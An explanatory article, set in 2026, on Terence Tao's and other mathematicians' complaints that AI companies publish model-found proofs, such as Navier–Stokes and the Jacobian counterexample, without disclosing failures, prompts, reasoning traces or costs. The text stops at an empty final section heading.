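# Mathematicians' complaint that AI companies hide how their models find proofs

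## What AI companies announced, and what they could have disclosed

In 2026, AI companies announced solutions to several famous open problems in mathematics. The proofs are correct, but in September the mathematician Terence Tao objected that the companies report their successes without their failures and publish proofs without disclosing how their models found them. Other mathematicians shared the concern for their own reasons, and an independent advisory group responded with a list of what to publish with each result.

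Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in 2006. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) calls him "arguably the best-known mathematician alive today". He regularly uses AI tools and is a prominent advocate of them. In March 2026 he said that AI now "saves more time than it wastes" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's forum.

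### From contest problems to Navier–Stokes

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Those problems are hard, but their setters already know the answers. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research-level questions. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

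In January 2026 two amateurs, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without finishing, used the public model GPT-5.2 Pro to settle one of the many questions left open by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI companies' own results then surpassed the amateurs'. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model, one it had not released, had refuted Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outsiders cannot rerun the work of an unreleased model. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's public model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, and on 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, another model it had not yet released.

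On 8 September, OpenAI announced the largest result so far: a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move, can start out moving smoothly and reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that begins at rest and, under a smooth outside force, forms a shrinking, lengthening vortex whose speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The result settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million in 2000. An internal OpenAI model did the work, running as about 10,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task over many steps, using tools and, in this case, exchanging messages. A dispute over credit began the same day with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University,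 who had announced related results hours earlier.

### A proof, a formal proof and an account of the search

A proof is a complete argument that a mathematical statement is true, but it need not show how anyone thought of it. The Jacobian result is a clear example because it is short enough to check by hand.

Take a rule that turns three numbers x, y and z into three new numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One can picture it as moving the points of space around. From the rule one can compute a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. If this is the same non-zero number everywhere, then, as Monash Lens explained in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the rule never folds or crushes space around a point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether another rule of the same kind can always undo such a rule, returning every point to where it started.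 The Jacobian conjecture was that the answer is yes. Alpöge's counterexample, a single case that refutes the general claim, computes the three new numbers like this:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4, nearly every term vanishes and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2, both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. The top line is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the middle line is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the bottom line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The two points have the same image, so the map has no inverse. A longer but routine calculation shows that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which completes the proof.

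Nobody could tell from those three lines how to find them. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao called the check "extremely quick" but wrote that the construction looks like "a massive miracle". He calculated that for formulas of this size, some 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel to zero, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A blind search would be very unlikely to find the construction. Within days of the announcement, Monash Lens noted that the details of Alpöge's prompts and the model's replies were not public.

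Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he too found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. So he worked out his own route, described in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026). He fixed a simple candidate for one of the three formulas, x + x²y + x³z, assumed that z appears in the other two only to the first power, and then made the simplest choice at each step until the determinant was constant. The result was Alpöge's map, up to a rescaling of the variables. But van den Essen already knew the answer when he chose his starting point. His note shows that a person could have found the counterexample with elementary algebra, but it is not evidence that Claude found it that way.

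Explaining why a proof works is different from showing how a model found it. Tao's blog post traces the example back to the multiplication of simple polynomials, which makes the cancellations far less surprising, but people worked out this explanation afterwards, too.

A formal proof is written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. In most of the announcements of 2026, that language is Lean. Writing in Lean is laborious because even obvious steps must be justified. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes Tao's first attempt, in October 2023, to translate a ten-page paper of his own. On paper he had simply asserted that three numbers, each greater than 1, add up to at least 3. For Lean he had to find an existing proof of that fact in a shared library and specify whether each "3" was a whole number or a real number. The translation took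 him nearly a month. AI models now do this work. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours.

Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry" in place of the missing step, so searching for the word is a crude but useful way for outsiders to check for gaps. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files OpenAI released for Astra's ten results contained no "sorry". A person still has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine pointed out in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Once that is done, the proof's correctness is practically settled.

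Formal checking does not guarantee that a proof is readable. In August 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and Buckmaster called the first version that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". Scientific American reported that they had to go through it step by step to make it understandable to other researchers. Formal checking also does not show how a result was found. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, needed only the three formulas to verify Alpöge's map with another proof-checking program, Isabelle, on the day they learned of it.

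### What a company could disclose

An account of how a model found a proof can be brief. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), which followed the Jacobian news by days, gives one in a few sentences. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro produced a counterexample in four variables, without human intervention after the initial prompt. In that prompt, the human author told the model that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to this related conjecture might therefore exist. Given the four-variable example, Claude Fable 5 found one in three variables. The account covers which models did the work, roughly what the author told them, and how far a person intervened. It omits failed attempts, cost, and what the models wrote along the way. A full account would include the model's name, the prompts, the human steering, the reasoning trace, the failed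 attempts, the time and cost, and the training data.

Naming a model lets anyone with access to it try to repeat the work. They could, for example, put the Jacobian question to Claude Fable 5. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI described its model only as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The model was still in training, and OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version partway through the run, so even a name would not have identified a single fixed system.

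Prompts are the instructions and background material that people give a model, at the start or during the work. Some of this text only serves to make the model try harder. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University worked with Tao on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. He found that it did better with phrases such as "You can do this". Barreto and Price learned to let GPT-5.2 treat a problem as easier than it was, because it made little progress on problems it treated as open. When OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most of it was "scaffolding" to get the model to put in the effort. Other prompts contain mathematical information. For example, telling a model that the Jacobian conjecture was false gives it a real hint on a related question, and readers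 who don't know about the hint will give the model too much credit.

Human steering is whatever people do after the first prompt, such as checking answers, discarding bad lines of attack and passing on good ones. It can be most of the work. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu picked out the correct fragments and fed them back with new prompts. After about 12 hours over three days, he had settled a simplified case. In the Navier–Stokes run, people steered the effort as a whole, for example by moving agents over from other problems and passing useful ideas between groups. Readers learn very little about either result from the label "AI-assisted", which fits both.

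A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Companies more often publish a reasoning summary, a shortened account usually written by a model. With the unit distance result, OpenAI released an abridged version of the trace. Length is one obstacle to releasing more. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments in which models write, while solving Navier–Stokes. At the usual rate of about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly a million books of 100,000 words each. No one could read a record that long, but people could search it with software.

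Failed attempts include dead ends on the way to a solution, which a full reasoning trace would contain, and problems that a model never solved. In this debate, "negative result" means an unsolved problem. Companies sometimes report these. A Google DeepMind team announced in May 2026 that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, a success rate of about 2.5 per cent. Tao, Gómez-Serrano and two DeepMind colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported that it improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Less information was public about Astra's ten results. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that the company had tried other major problems too: "Sadly, no Millennium Prize Problems (yet)", as The Decoder quoted him. He acknowledged failure but did not give enough information to calculate a success rate.

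Time and cost mean the hours a run took and the price of its computing. By OpenAI's figures, the tokens for Astra's ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the rates it charges outside developers, whereas its executives put the price of Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Such figures are hard to interpret unless the failed attempts are reported too. DeepMind gave its cost as a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means every problem attempted, and the figure was, say, $300, then the 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. OpenAI did publish a total for the Millennium problems, 300 billion tokens across everything it attempted, and more than half of the text its agents wrote was for problems other than Navier–Stokes.

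Training data is the material a model learned from before anyone gave it the problem. It matters because an apparently new proof may be an old one that the model has absorbed. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by AI alone. Within hours, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had dealt with it himself in a 1977 paper. The mathematicians behind First Proof chose questions unlikely to appear in any training data for the same reason. A model may also look things up while it works, as OpenAI's agents could in a stored copy of the internet, so a record of training data would not cover every source of ideas. Someone who uses a public model can supply most of the other layers from their own files. The Gaussian moments paper's author knew the prompts and could have counted the failures, but had no way to know what ChatGPT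 had learned from. With an internal model, the company holds the information for all seven layers.

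## Terence Tao's complaint: undisclosed failures and undisclosed process

On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao posted a four-part thread on Mastodon about the supply of good open problems, which he thought AI was using up. His complaint about disclosure takes up only part of a sentence in the third post, where he gives it as one reason mathematicians can no longer see which problems are beyond AI.

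### How mathematics could run short of problems

Tao had recently compared solving good open problems to mining a non-renewable resource. He admitted that this sounds odd, since there are infinitely many questions to ask, but a country surrounded by ocean can still run out of drinking water. Anyone can produce an open problem in seconds, such as finding the digit of pi at position 10^(10^10), which is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. He wrote that most such questions show no sign of leading to further insights or connections. Others are so easy, or so far beyond known techniques, that nobody learns anything from trying to solve them.

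A good problem is slightly out of reach, and mathematicians pose it for what they expect to learn while trying to solve it. Tao described this in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. Someone working on a hard problem may invent a technique. Other researchers then use it, students learn it, textbooks cover it, and the resulting theory may prove useful elsewhere. Because these benefits usually came together, mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of all of them.

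To pick a good problem, a mathematician needs to know roughly how hard a field's questions are, relative to each other and to the available methods. Tao calls this the difficulty landscape. If standard methods settle most questions about an object in an afternoon, but one similar-looking question has defeated good mathematicians for ten years, the field is probably missing an idea, and that question is a sensible place to look for it.

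Tao claims that AI has "flattened" this landscape in many areas. If a model settles the afternoon questions and the ten-year question in the same night, mathematicians can no longer use the contrast between them to decide where to look. In principle, they could instead use the contrast between problems that AI can and can't solve. The electronic calculator also made a lot of hard work trivial, but everyone could see that it did arithmetic and didn't write proofs. With AI, Tao saw "no clear frontiers". He couldn't say where AI-hard problems begin, but he was sure that they still exist, because there is no upper limit to difficulty and some questions are undecidable, meaning that the accepted axioms allow neither a proof nor a disproof.

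Tao gave two reasons for the missing frontier. The first is that the technology changes so quickly. The second, which he said compounds the first, is "the refusal of AI companies to disclose their negative results" (the problems their models failed to solve) or to reveal how they reached their solutions.

A list of failures would show roughly where the models' abilities end, and an account of the process would help explain why they end there. If a model solved a problem by combining two known techniques that nobody had put together, it can probably find similar combinations. If it succeeded only after a person gave it the crucial hint, its success is much weaker evidence that it can solve similar problems.

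### Forty solutions from 50 attempts, or from 4,000

Suppose two companies each announce solutions to 40 open problems in the same field. Company A tried 50 problems and Company B tried 4,000, but neither discloses its failures. Readers therefore can't see that Company A solved 80% of the problems it tried and Company B solved 1%.

A professor in that field has five problems to give to new doctoral students, and each will take a student about three years. Company A's model solves 80 per cent of the problems it tries. If hers are typical of those the companies tried, she should expect the model to solve four of the five as soon as someone gives them to it. If its success on each problem is also independent of the others, the chance that it solves none is about 1 in 3,000. If she knew this, she would probably look for a different kind of project. She would also want to see Company A's ten failures,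 because in a field where the model solves most problems, those it can't solve are the best candidates for needing an idea the field doesn't yet have.

Company B's model solves 1 per cent of the problems it tries. The chance that it solves none of her five problems is then about 95 per cent, so she can hand them out much as she would have before. The 40 solutions mainly show her what the easy problems in her field look like.

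In either case, the announcements contain 40 correct proofs, possibly the same 40. Reading the proofs closely or checking them in Lean won't help, because she needs to know about problems that the announcements never mention. If she wrongly assumes that every company is like A, she abandons good projects. If she wrongly assumes that they are all like B, her students may spend years on questions that a model could settle overnight.

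Even the number of attempts wouldn't be enough to judge the models. Suppose the two companies have identical models that can solve only 40 of the 4,000 problems. Company B tried them all, whereas Company A tried only the 50 that experts considered most promising, which happened to include all 40. Company B's success rate is 1 per cent and Company A's is 80 per cent, though the models are equally capable. The professor would also need to know which problems the models failed on and how much effort went into each attempt. A failure after one prompt and 20 minutes is weak evidence of what thousands of agents could do in a week.

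In January 2026 Tao praised Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven for recording both the successes and the failures of leading models on open problems. Based on their records, he put the true success rate on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes overwhelmingly among the easier ones. More than 600 Erdős problems were open at the time, so even that rate would yield roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a steady run of impressive announcements. In May, Google DeepMind announced 9 solutions from 353 attempts, a similarly low rate of about 2.5%.

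The second round of First Proof, by contrast, gave ten research-level problems to four AI systems built on public models. Tao reported in his Congress essay that expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten. But the mathematicians who contributed the problems had already solved them, so all ten were within human reach, and an open Erdős problem may not be. The First Proof and Erdős figures can both be accurate, and readers can interpret them because the organisers and record-keepers explained what they had tried.

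### "Analysis-required" problems, and the fear of sharing

In response, Tao proposes marking some problems "analysis-required" so that solvers know the people who posed them want an explanation along with the answer. The idea fits his suggestion on Mastodon, three days before the thread, that AI companies compete to be first with "a new mathematical insight" instead of the first solution to an unsolved problem.

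Alpöge's three formulas, for example, settled the Jacobian conjecture, but Tao and van den Essen had to make sense of them. Under an "analysis-required" label, whoever announced the solution would be responsible for part of that work.

The label can't stop a company from publishing a bare answer, though, and once the answer is out, nobody can go back to working on the question without it. A company could also meet the request with an after-the-fact explanation like van den Essen's and still disclose nothing about how its model found the proof. Such an explanation would help mathematicians learn from a solved problem, but they wouldn't know which problems a model had failed to solve.

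Tao also worried in the thread that mathematicians will stop telling each other what they are working on. He argued that promising problems are the scarce resource when solutions are plentiful, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can now trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves, which he thought would reverse centuries of open science and seriously damage the field in the long term.

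Mathematicians who talk about unfinished work have always risked being overtaken. The risk was usually worth taking because talks bring corrections and collaborators, and a rival needed expertise and months of effort to catch up. If a rival with enough computing power needs only the question, the risk is much harder to justify. Tao returned to this fear in October, after OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts at once. According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), he said that the release had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and could discourage people from sharing problems they hope to pursue. Junior researchers are especially exposed because a doctoral student may have only one project.

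### What Tao said before and after the thread

For more than a year, Tao had been asking how companies test their models. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, he pointed out on Mastodon that what AI can do depends on how one tests it. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, cited the remark in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. She explained that models often write several solutions to a problem, grade them and submit only the best, like a group of students who work separately but hand in one paper. The companies published their scores but not the number of tries behind each answer. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said that his organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had helped.

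Tao warmed to the tools themselves over the same period. In September 2024 he compared using an OpenAI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. Nicholson reported that by March 2026 Tao was regularly using ChatGPT to produce code and images for his research.

In his January post about Erdős problems, Tao described unreported failures as a source of statistical bias. He wrote that people whose tool gets nowhere have little incentive to announce it, and that the news is less likely to spread if they do. He applied this to individual users as well as to companies. In April he told Quanta Magazine that AI was achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". He also looked forward to mathematicians using AI on thousands of problems at once and doing "statistical studies" of them. Such studies would be of little use if they included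 only the problems AI had solved, so Tao needed reports of failures for the research he hoped to see as well as for judging the companies.

The Congress essay, dated 18 August, contains most of the September complaint. Tao wrote there that much of the public evidence about AI's abilities suffers from severe reporting bias: "successes are announced and failures are not". He also wrote that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used, and how far earlier literature had covered the problem. But he set these issues aside, asking readers to assume that AI will soon be good at research mathematics and then asking what mathematicians want from their subject.

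His answer gives more weight to the process behind a proof than his earlier remarks did. Tao argued that for a solution to be of lasting use, someone has to find it, verify it, explain it clearly, persuade other mathematicians to absorb it into their own work, and fit it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the rest. Authors can help with the later stages by describing their insights and false starts. He also valued what he called "natural friction", the unusually careful lemma or rewritten paragraph that shows where the author struggled and where a reader should slow down. The essay shows a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered in notes by a young and frustrated Tao. He came to understand Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through such texts.

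AI tools leave little of this behind. In the lecture, as quoted in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, Tao accepted that mathematicians were partly responsible. They had judged work by its results and never put much emphasis on process. That was fine, he said, "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process". In the essay, he proposed that authors should not publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it with correct attribution.

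Before the September thread, Tao had mostly treated undisclosed failures as an obstacle to measuring AI. In the thread, he said they also made it harder to decide what to work on. In January he had written of a lack of incentive, but he now wrote of a "refusal", which puts the responsibility on the companies. Three days later, he and 24 other Fields medallists published a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), about the conflict between the companies' aims and those of mathematics.

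Tao then became more critical of the companies' priorities. In August he had warned that pursuing one goal of mathematics too hard "may cause" the others to suffer. On 9 October he gave a public lecture at Caltech, originally planned for May under the title "Machine Assisted Proof". Tao (2026) explained in *Math 2.0*, the accompanying blog post, that recent events had changed the talk significantly. In the slides he went further than in August, arguing that counting solved problems had been a fairly accurate proxy for the health of mathematics while proofs were scarce, but that it "has become misaligned" and that pursuing it blindly was now "actively harmful".

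Tao used his harshest phrase on 27 November, on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are "sitting on this pile of toxic waste that they need to deal with" and then do "some minimal cleanup". He meant that the companies now treat proofs as an unwanted by-product of training their models, not that the proofs were wrong. Until the previous year, he said, they had needed academics to choose problems and check the answers, but now they could work "completely internally". They rarely disclosed how they had made a proof, how much computing it had taken or what data they had used. He still called AI "a wonderful tool" and was "still positive about AI broadly".

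Some of the anger in the coverage comes from people other than Tao. The Economist's article on the Fields medallists' declaration described top mathematicians as "outraged", a stronger word than Tao used in the thread. On 7 October his blog carried a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, marked as a guest post, that accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". Faisal also reports that Tao joined a call in October to boycott OpenAI, but gives no source. Tao's own words show that he wants AI in mathematics but has lost patience with how the companies do it.

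### What full disclosure would change

Tao's word "refusal" was already too sweeping in September, because DeepMind had published its 353 attempts and OpenAI had disclosed how many tokens it spent in total on the Millennium problems it tried. But that total was of little use to a professor choosing thesis problems. It would be fairer to say that companies disclosed what they chose to, and seldom in enough detail to show which problems their best models could not solve.

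The argument about the missing frontier depends most on disclosure. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported the hope that once the easier Erdős problems are solved, "a core of interesting, difficult problems" will remain and show the limits of present knowledge. That core would be the frontier Tao was looking for. But an outsider can't tell whether a problem remains open because the best models failed on it or because nobody gave it to them. Tao also wrote in his slides that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". Anyone can confirm that a problem is unsolved, but often only the companies know how much computing they have used on it.

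A published list of failures would also go out of date quickly, as Tao's first reason for the missing frontier implies. In January he saw no sign that even the typical Erdős problem was within reach of AI. Less than eight months later, OpenAI's agents had solved a Millennium problem. Companies would have to give the date, the model and a measure of effort for each failure, and retest old problems whenever they had a better model. Even then, the list would show only where the frontier had recently been. That is still far better than nothing for someone about to commit three years to a problem, though less useful than the stable boundary that the calculator left.

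Tao's worries about hidden failures and a shortage of good problems are in some tension. If AI fails on 99 per cent of the problems it tries, the shortage is some way off, but if it solves most of them, there are few failures to hide. The two worries fit together only if the success rate differs greatly from one area to another, and Tao did limit his claim to "many areas of the subject". Mathematicians would need to see the failures field by field to find out which areas those are, which is another reason to ask for them.

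Disclosing the process matters most for learning from solved problems. People can often work out afterwards why a proof works, as they did with the Jacobian counterexample, but not which other approaches the model tried first or why it abandoned them. Tao thinks these false starts are useful to readers, but only the companies can supply them, and only if they have kept the records.

The fear that good problems will run out hardly depends on disclosure. If a company solved a hundred good problems and published every prompt, trace and failed attempt, those problems would still be gone. Readers would learn more from each solution, and might find new questions in the records, but they would lose the chance to develop the ideas themselves. Full disclosure could even speed up the losses, because other companies with strong models could learn which problem to try next from a detailed account of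 a near miss, and could easily reuse a successful prompt.

Thorough reports would not reduce the reluctance to share either. Researchers who keep quiet about a promising question fear what a company will do with it, and a report published after the company has solved it would come too late. To ease that fear, companies would have to avoid some problems, or agree to wait for the people already working on them. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians and physicists who advise AI companies without pay, opened its first statement by asking companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models, according to the Association for Human Mathematics.

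## Why other mathematicians want the reasoning as well as the proof

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which is about what mathematicians lose when AI solves a problem. Three days earlier, Tao had written a thread about which problems AI can't solve. The declaration came out of a week of discussions, and Tao regretted that the signatories had no time to consult more widely. Almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed it by 13 September, according to *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026).

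### Problems as a proxy for understanding

The medallists argue that mathematicians' real goal is conceptual understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. Tao had explained in his Congress essay why solved problems used to be a fair measure of that understanding. The medallists fear that if AI produces solutions faster and faster, nobody will do the slower work of discussing and simplifying the ideas behind them.

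David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, described in *The fall of the theorem economy* how the proxy worked in his own career. He made his name by proving a classical conjecture about certain groups of symmetries, but he thinks much more highly of two definitions in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. One of them was the "magic ingredient" in his proof, and the language they introduced was later used in a 700-page book. Definitions on their own earn a mathematician little recognition, but proving the conjecture let other people see that his were good. If a model had proved it by a long calculation, without the definitions, the proof would not have been a sign of a new concept.

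The view that understanding is the goal of mathematics is much older than AI models that find proofs. In 1994 William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of the answer. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Benjamin Collas, 2026) quotes a passage in which Thurston compared measuring progress in theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) recall a related argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem comes to be believed only after people have read, criticised and generalised it and absorbed it into their own work.

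These dates suggest that mathematicians valued understanding before they lost their lead in proving theorems. Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, cites Thurston's essay to answer the suspicion that they have only just started to: "We are not inventing a consolation prize for humans". But the profession did reward theorems above everything else. Bessis describes unwritten rules under which definitions are worth nothing, expository work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems.

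The medallists also complain that companies often announce solutions "in a rush, leaving no time for a proper writeup". Authors normally use that time to isolate new methods, stating useful steps separately from the proof so that others can apply them elsewhere. They also look for the earlier work behind the proof and cite it. The medallists see serious questions of attribution and plagiarism when nobody does this.

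The declaration's signatories want companies, mathematicians and society to deal with the problem urgently, but they don't specify what anyone should publish. They don't ask for prompts, reasoning traces or lists of failures. A company could address most of their complaint by holding a proof back until someone had written it up well and traced its sources, while still keeping the model's reasoning private.

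### Cohn's technical debt

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Henry Cohn (2026) argued that even people who care only about useful answers need understanding. He thinks they can't just ask mathematicians for an answer and skip the explanation, because people who lack crucial understanding can't tell what they need to know. The question they ask is probably not the one that would help them most, and an answer in isolation probably isn't what they need either. He thinks this is why applied mathematics so often takes close collaboration.

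An engineer who simulates airflow learns very little from the bare fact that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed. She still doesn't know whether it could happen under the forces she deals with, or whether a small disturbance would prevent it. She needs some idea of how the construction works even to think of these questions, let alone answer them.

Cohn also argues that nobody can absorb a deep idea passively. Readers have to question it and rebuild it for themselves, so a discovery takes a great deal of work from the whole community after its author has finished. His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. Cohn hasn't studied the proof and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Mochizuki disclosed his argument publicly and at great length, but that wasn't enough for other mathematicians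 to understand it fully, and it has had much less impact than one would hope.

Cohn's title borrows the term "technical debt" from software. Programmers who write code in a hurry save time now, but someone has to spend time on it later. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* (2025) compares this debt to a loan. The principal is the work of modernising and restructuring the code, and the interest is the extra complexity that slows down maintenance until someone does that work.

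A correct but impenetrable proof needs more work before people can learn from it. Cohn describes AI solutions as often "cryptic, messy, ad hoc, poorly motivated", even when they contain important new ideas. He says human proofs often start out that way too, but their authors try hard not to leave them like that. If nobody does this work, each reader has to struggle through the same argument. Twenty people who each lose a month to it have probably spent more time than one good expositor would have needed.

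The company that announces the proof leaves this work to the proof's readers. Cohn notes that the community gives them less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, although he expects that to change. Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, had made a similar argument in August. He wrote that a machine can now certify correctness, which is the easier half of the job. The rest, "reading, situating, repairing, teaching", falls to researchers and takes years. Economists call a burden that people create and leave to others an externality.

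A solution can also leave everyone better off. Cohn had tried for years to find the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, the problem whose solution won Maryna Viazovska the Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution opened up many lines of work he could contribute to. Within days, he, Viazovska and three colleagues had adapted her method to 24 dimensions. He objects to solutions that give the people who posed the problem nothing to work with, not to someone else solving it first.

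The first paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction, by Peter Constantin, Mihaela Ignatova and Vlad Vicol, appeared nine days after the announcement. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they used Claude and ChatGPT most heavily for "deciphering the statements of the OpenAI paper". They needed several sessions to extract the main properties of the solutions, which they then checked against the paper and, with help from two colleagues, the Lean code. OpenAI could have saved them much of that work by writing a clearer paper. Even so, nine days is very quick. Scott Armstrong, one of the two colleagues, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers expect understanding to come after the proof instead of before it, but still within weeks.

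They may well be right about Navier–Stokes, which every specialist wanted to read about, but that is less certain for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October, which fully or partially solve 372 problems. DeMillo and Lipton argue that human attention is limited and that a flood of unexamined papers will overwhelm it. Even academics who use AI carefully add to the flood. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) admits that the mathematicians behind its AI-generated solutions can't digest them all. It suggests that groups openly announce which result they plan to work through, publish a readable version under their own names that acknowledges the AI's part, and present it at conferences as their reward.

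AI may also help to explain the proofs it finds. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) points out that Tao disclosed that his own "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas AI had generated for him. Still, in August Tao judged that AI tools had a "decidedly mixed record" at exposition. Idrissi finds that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a passing phrase. Models could easily get better at this within a year, which would weaken Cohn's argument about messy proofs but not his argument that readers must rebuild ideas for themselves.

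### Answers, ancestors and open conversation

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) offer an explanation for why mathematicians never had to ask for understanding before. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people what makes the statement true. In the past, no one could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, so whoever had the proof also had something to teach. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore call OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result an answer, and withhold the word "solution" until mathematicians can understand and use it. They are just as wary of big ideas with incomplete proofs, such as work by Thurston himself, whose critics complained in 1993 that such results could become a "roadblock".

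Nestor Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, thinks mathematicians should be proud when a language model has a good mathematical idea. He adopts the view that large models are a "cultural and social technology", a way for people to draw on what others have worked out, and he distinguishes the technology from the companies that sell it. On this view, a model's proof partly belongs to the mathematicians whose work it learned from. Guillen felt vindicated when Tristan Buckmaster gave considerable credit for his and Alpöge's result on the Euler equations to the ideas of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If Guillen is right, an announcement that leaves such people out misdescribes the result, even if it explains the mathematics clearly.

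Like Tao, Antonio Auffinger (2026) worries in *Open problems, open mathematics* that researchers will stop sharing ideas. Colleagues have already told him they will no longer post papers on arXiv, the site where mathematicians share work before publication. Trainees have rushed papers online for fear that others would carry out strategies they had already outlined. These are anecdotes, but he admits that he too now tells his students to be careful. He suggests learning from biology. During the Human Genome Project, researchers agreed to release DNA sequences quickly, and a later agreement balanced this with recognition for the people who had produced the data. It also gave duties to data users and funding agencies. Auffinger doesn't know what the equivalent would be in mathematics, but he wants people to start looking for it.

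### Mathematicians who see it differently

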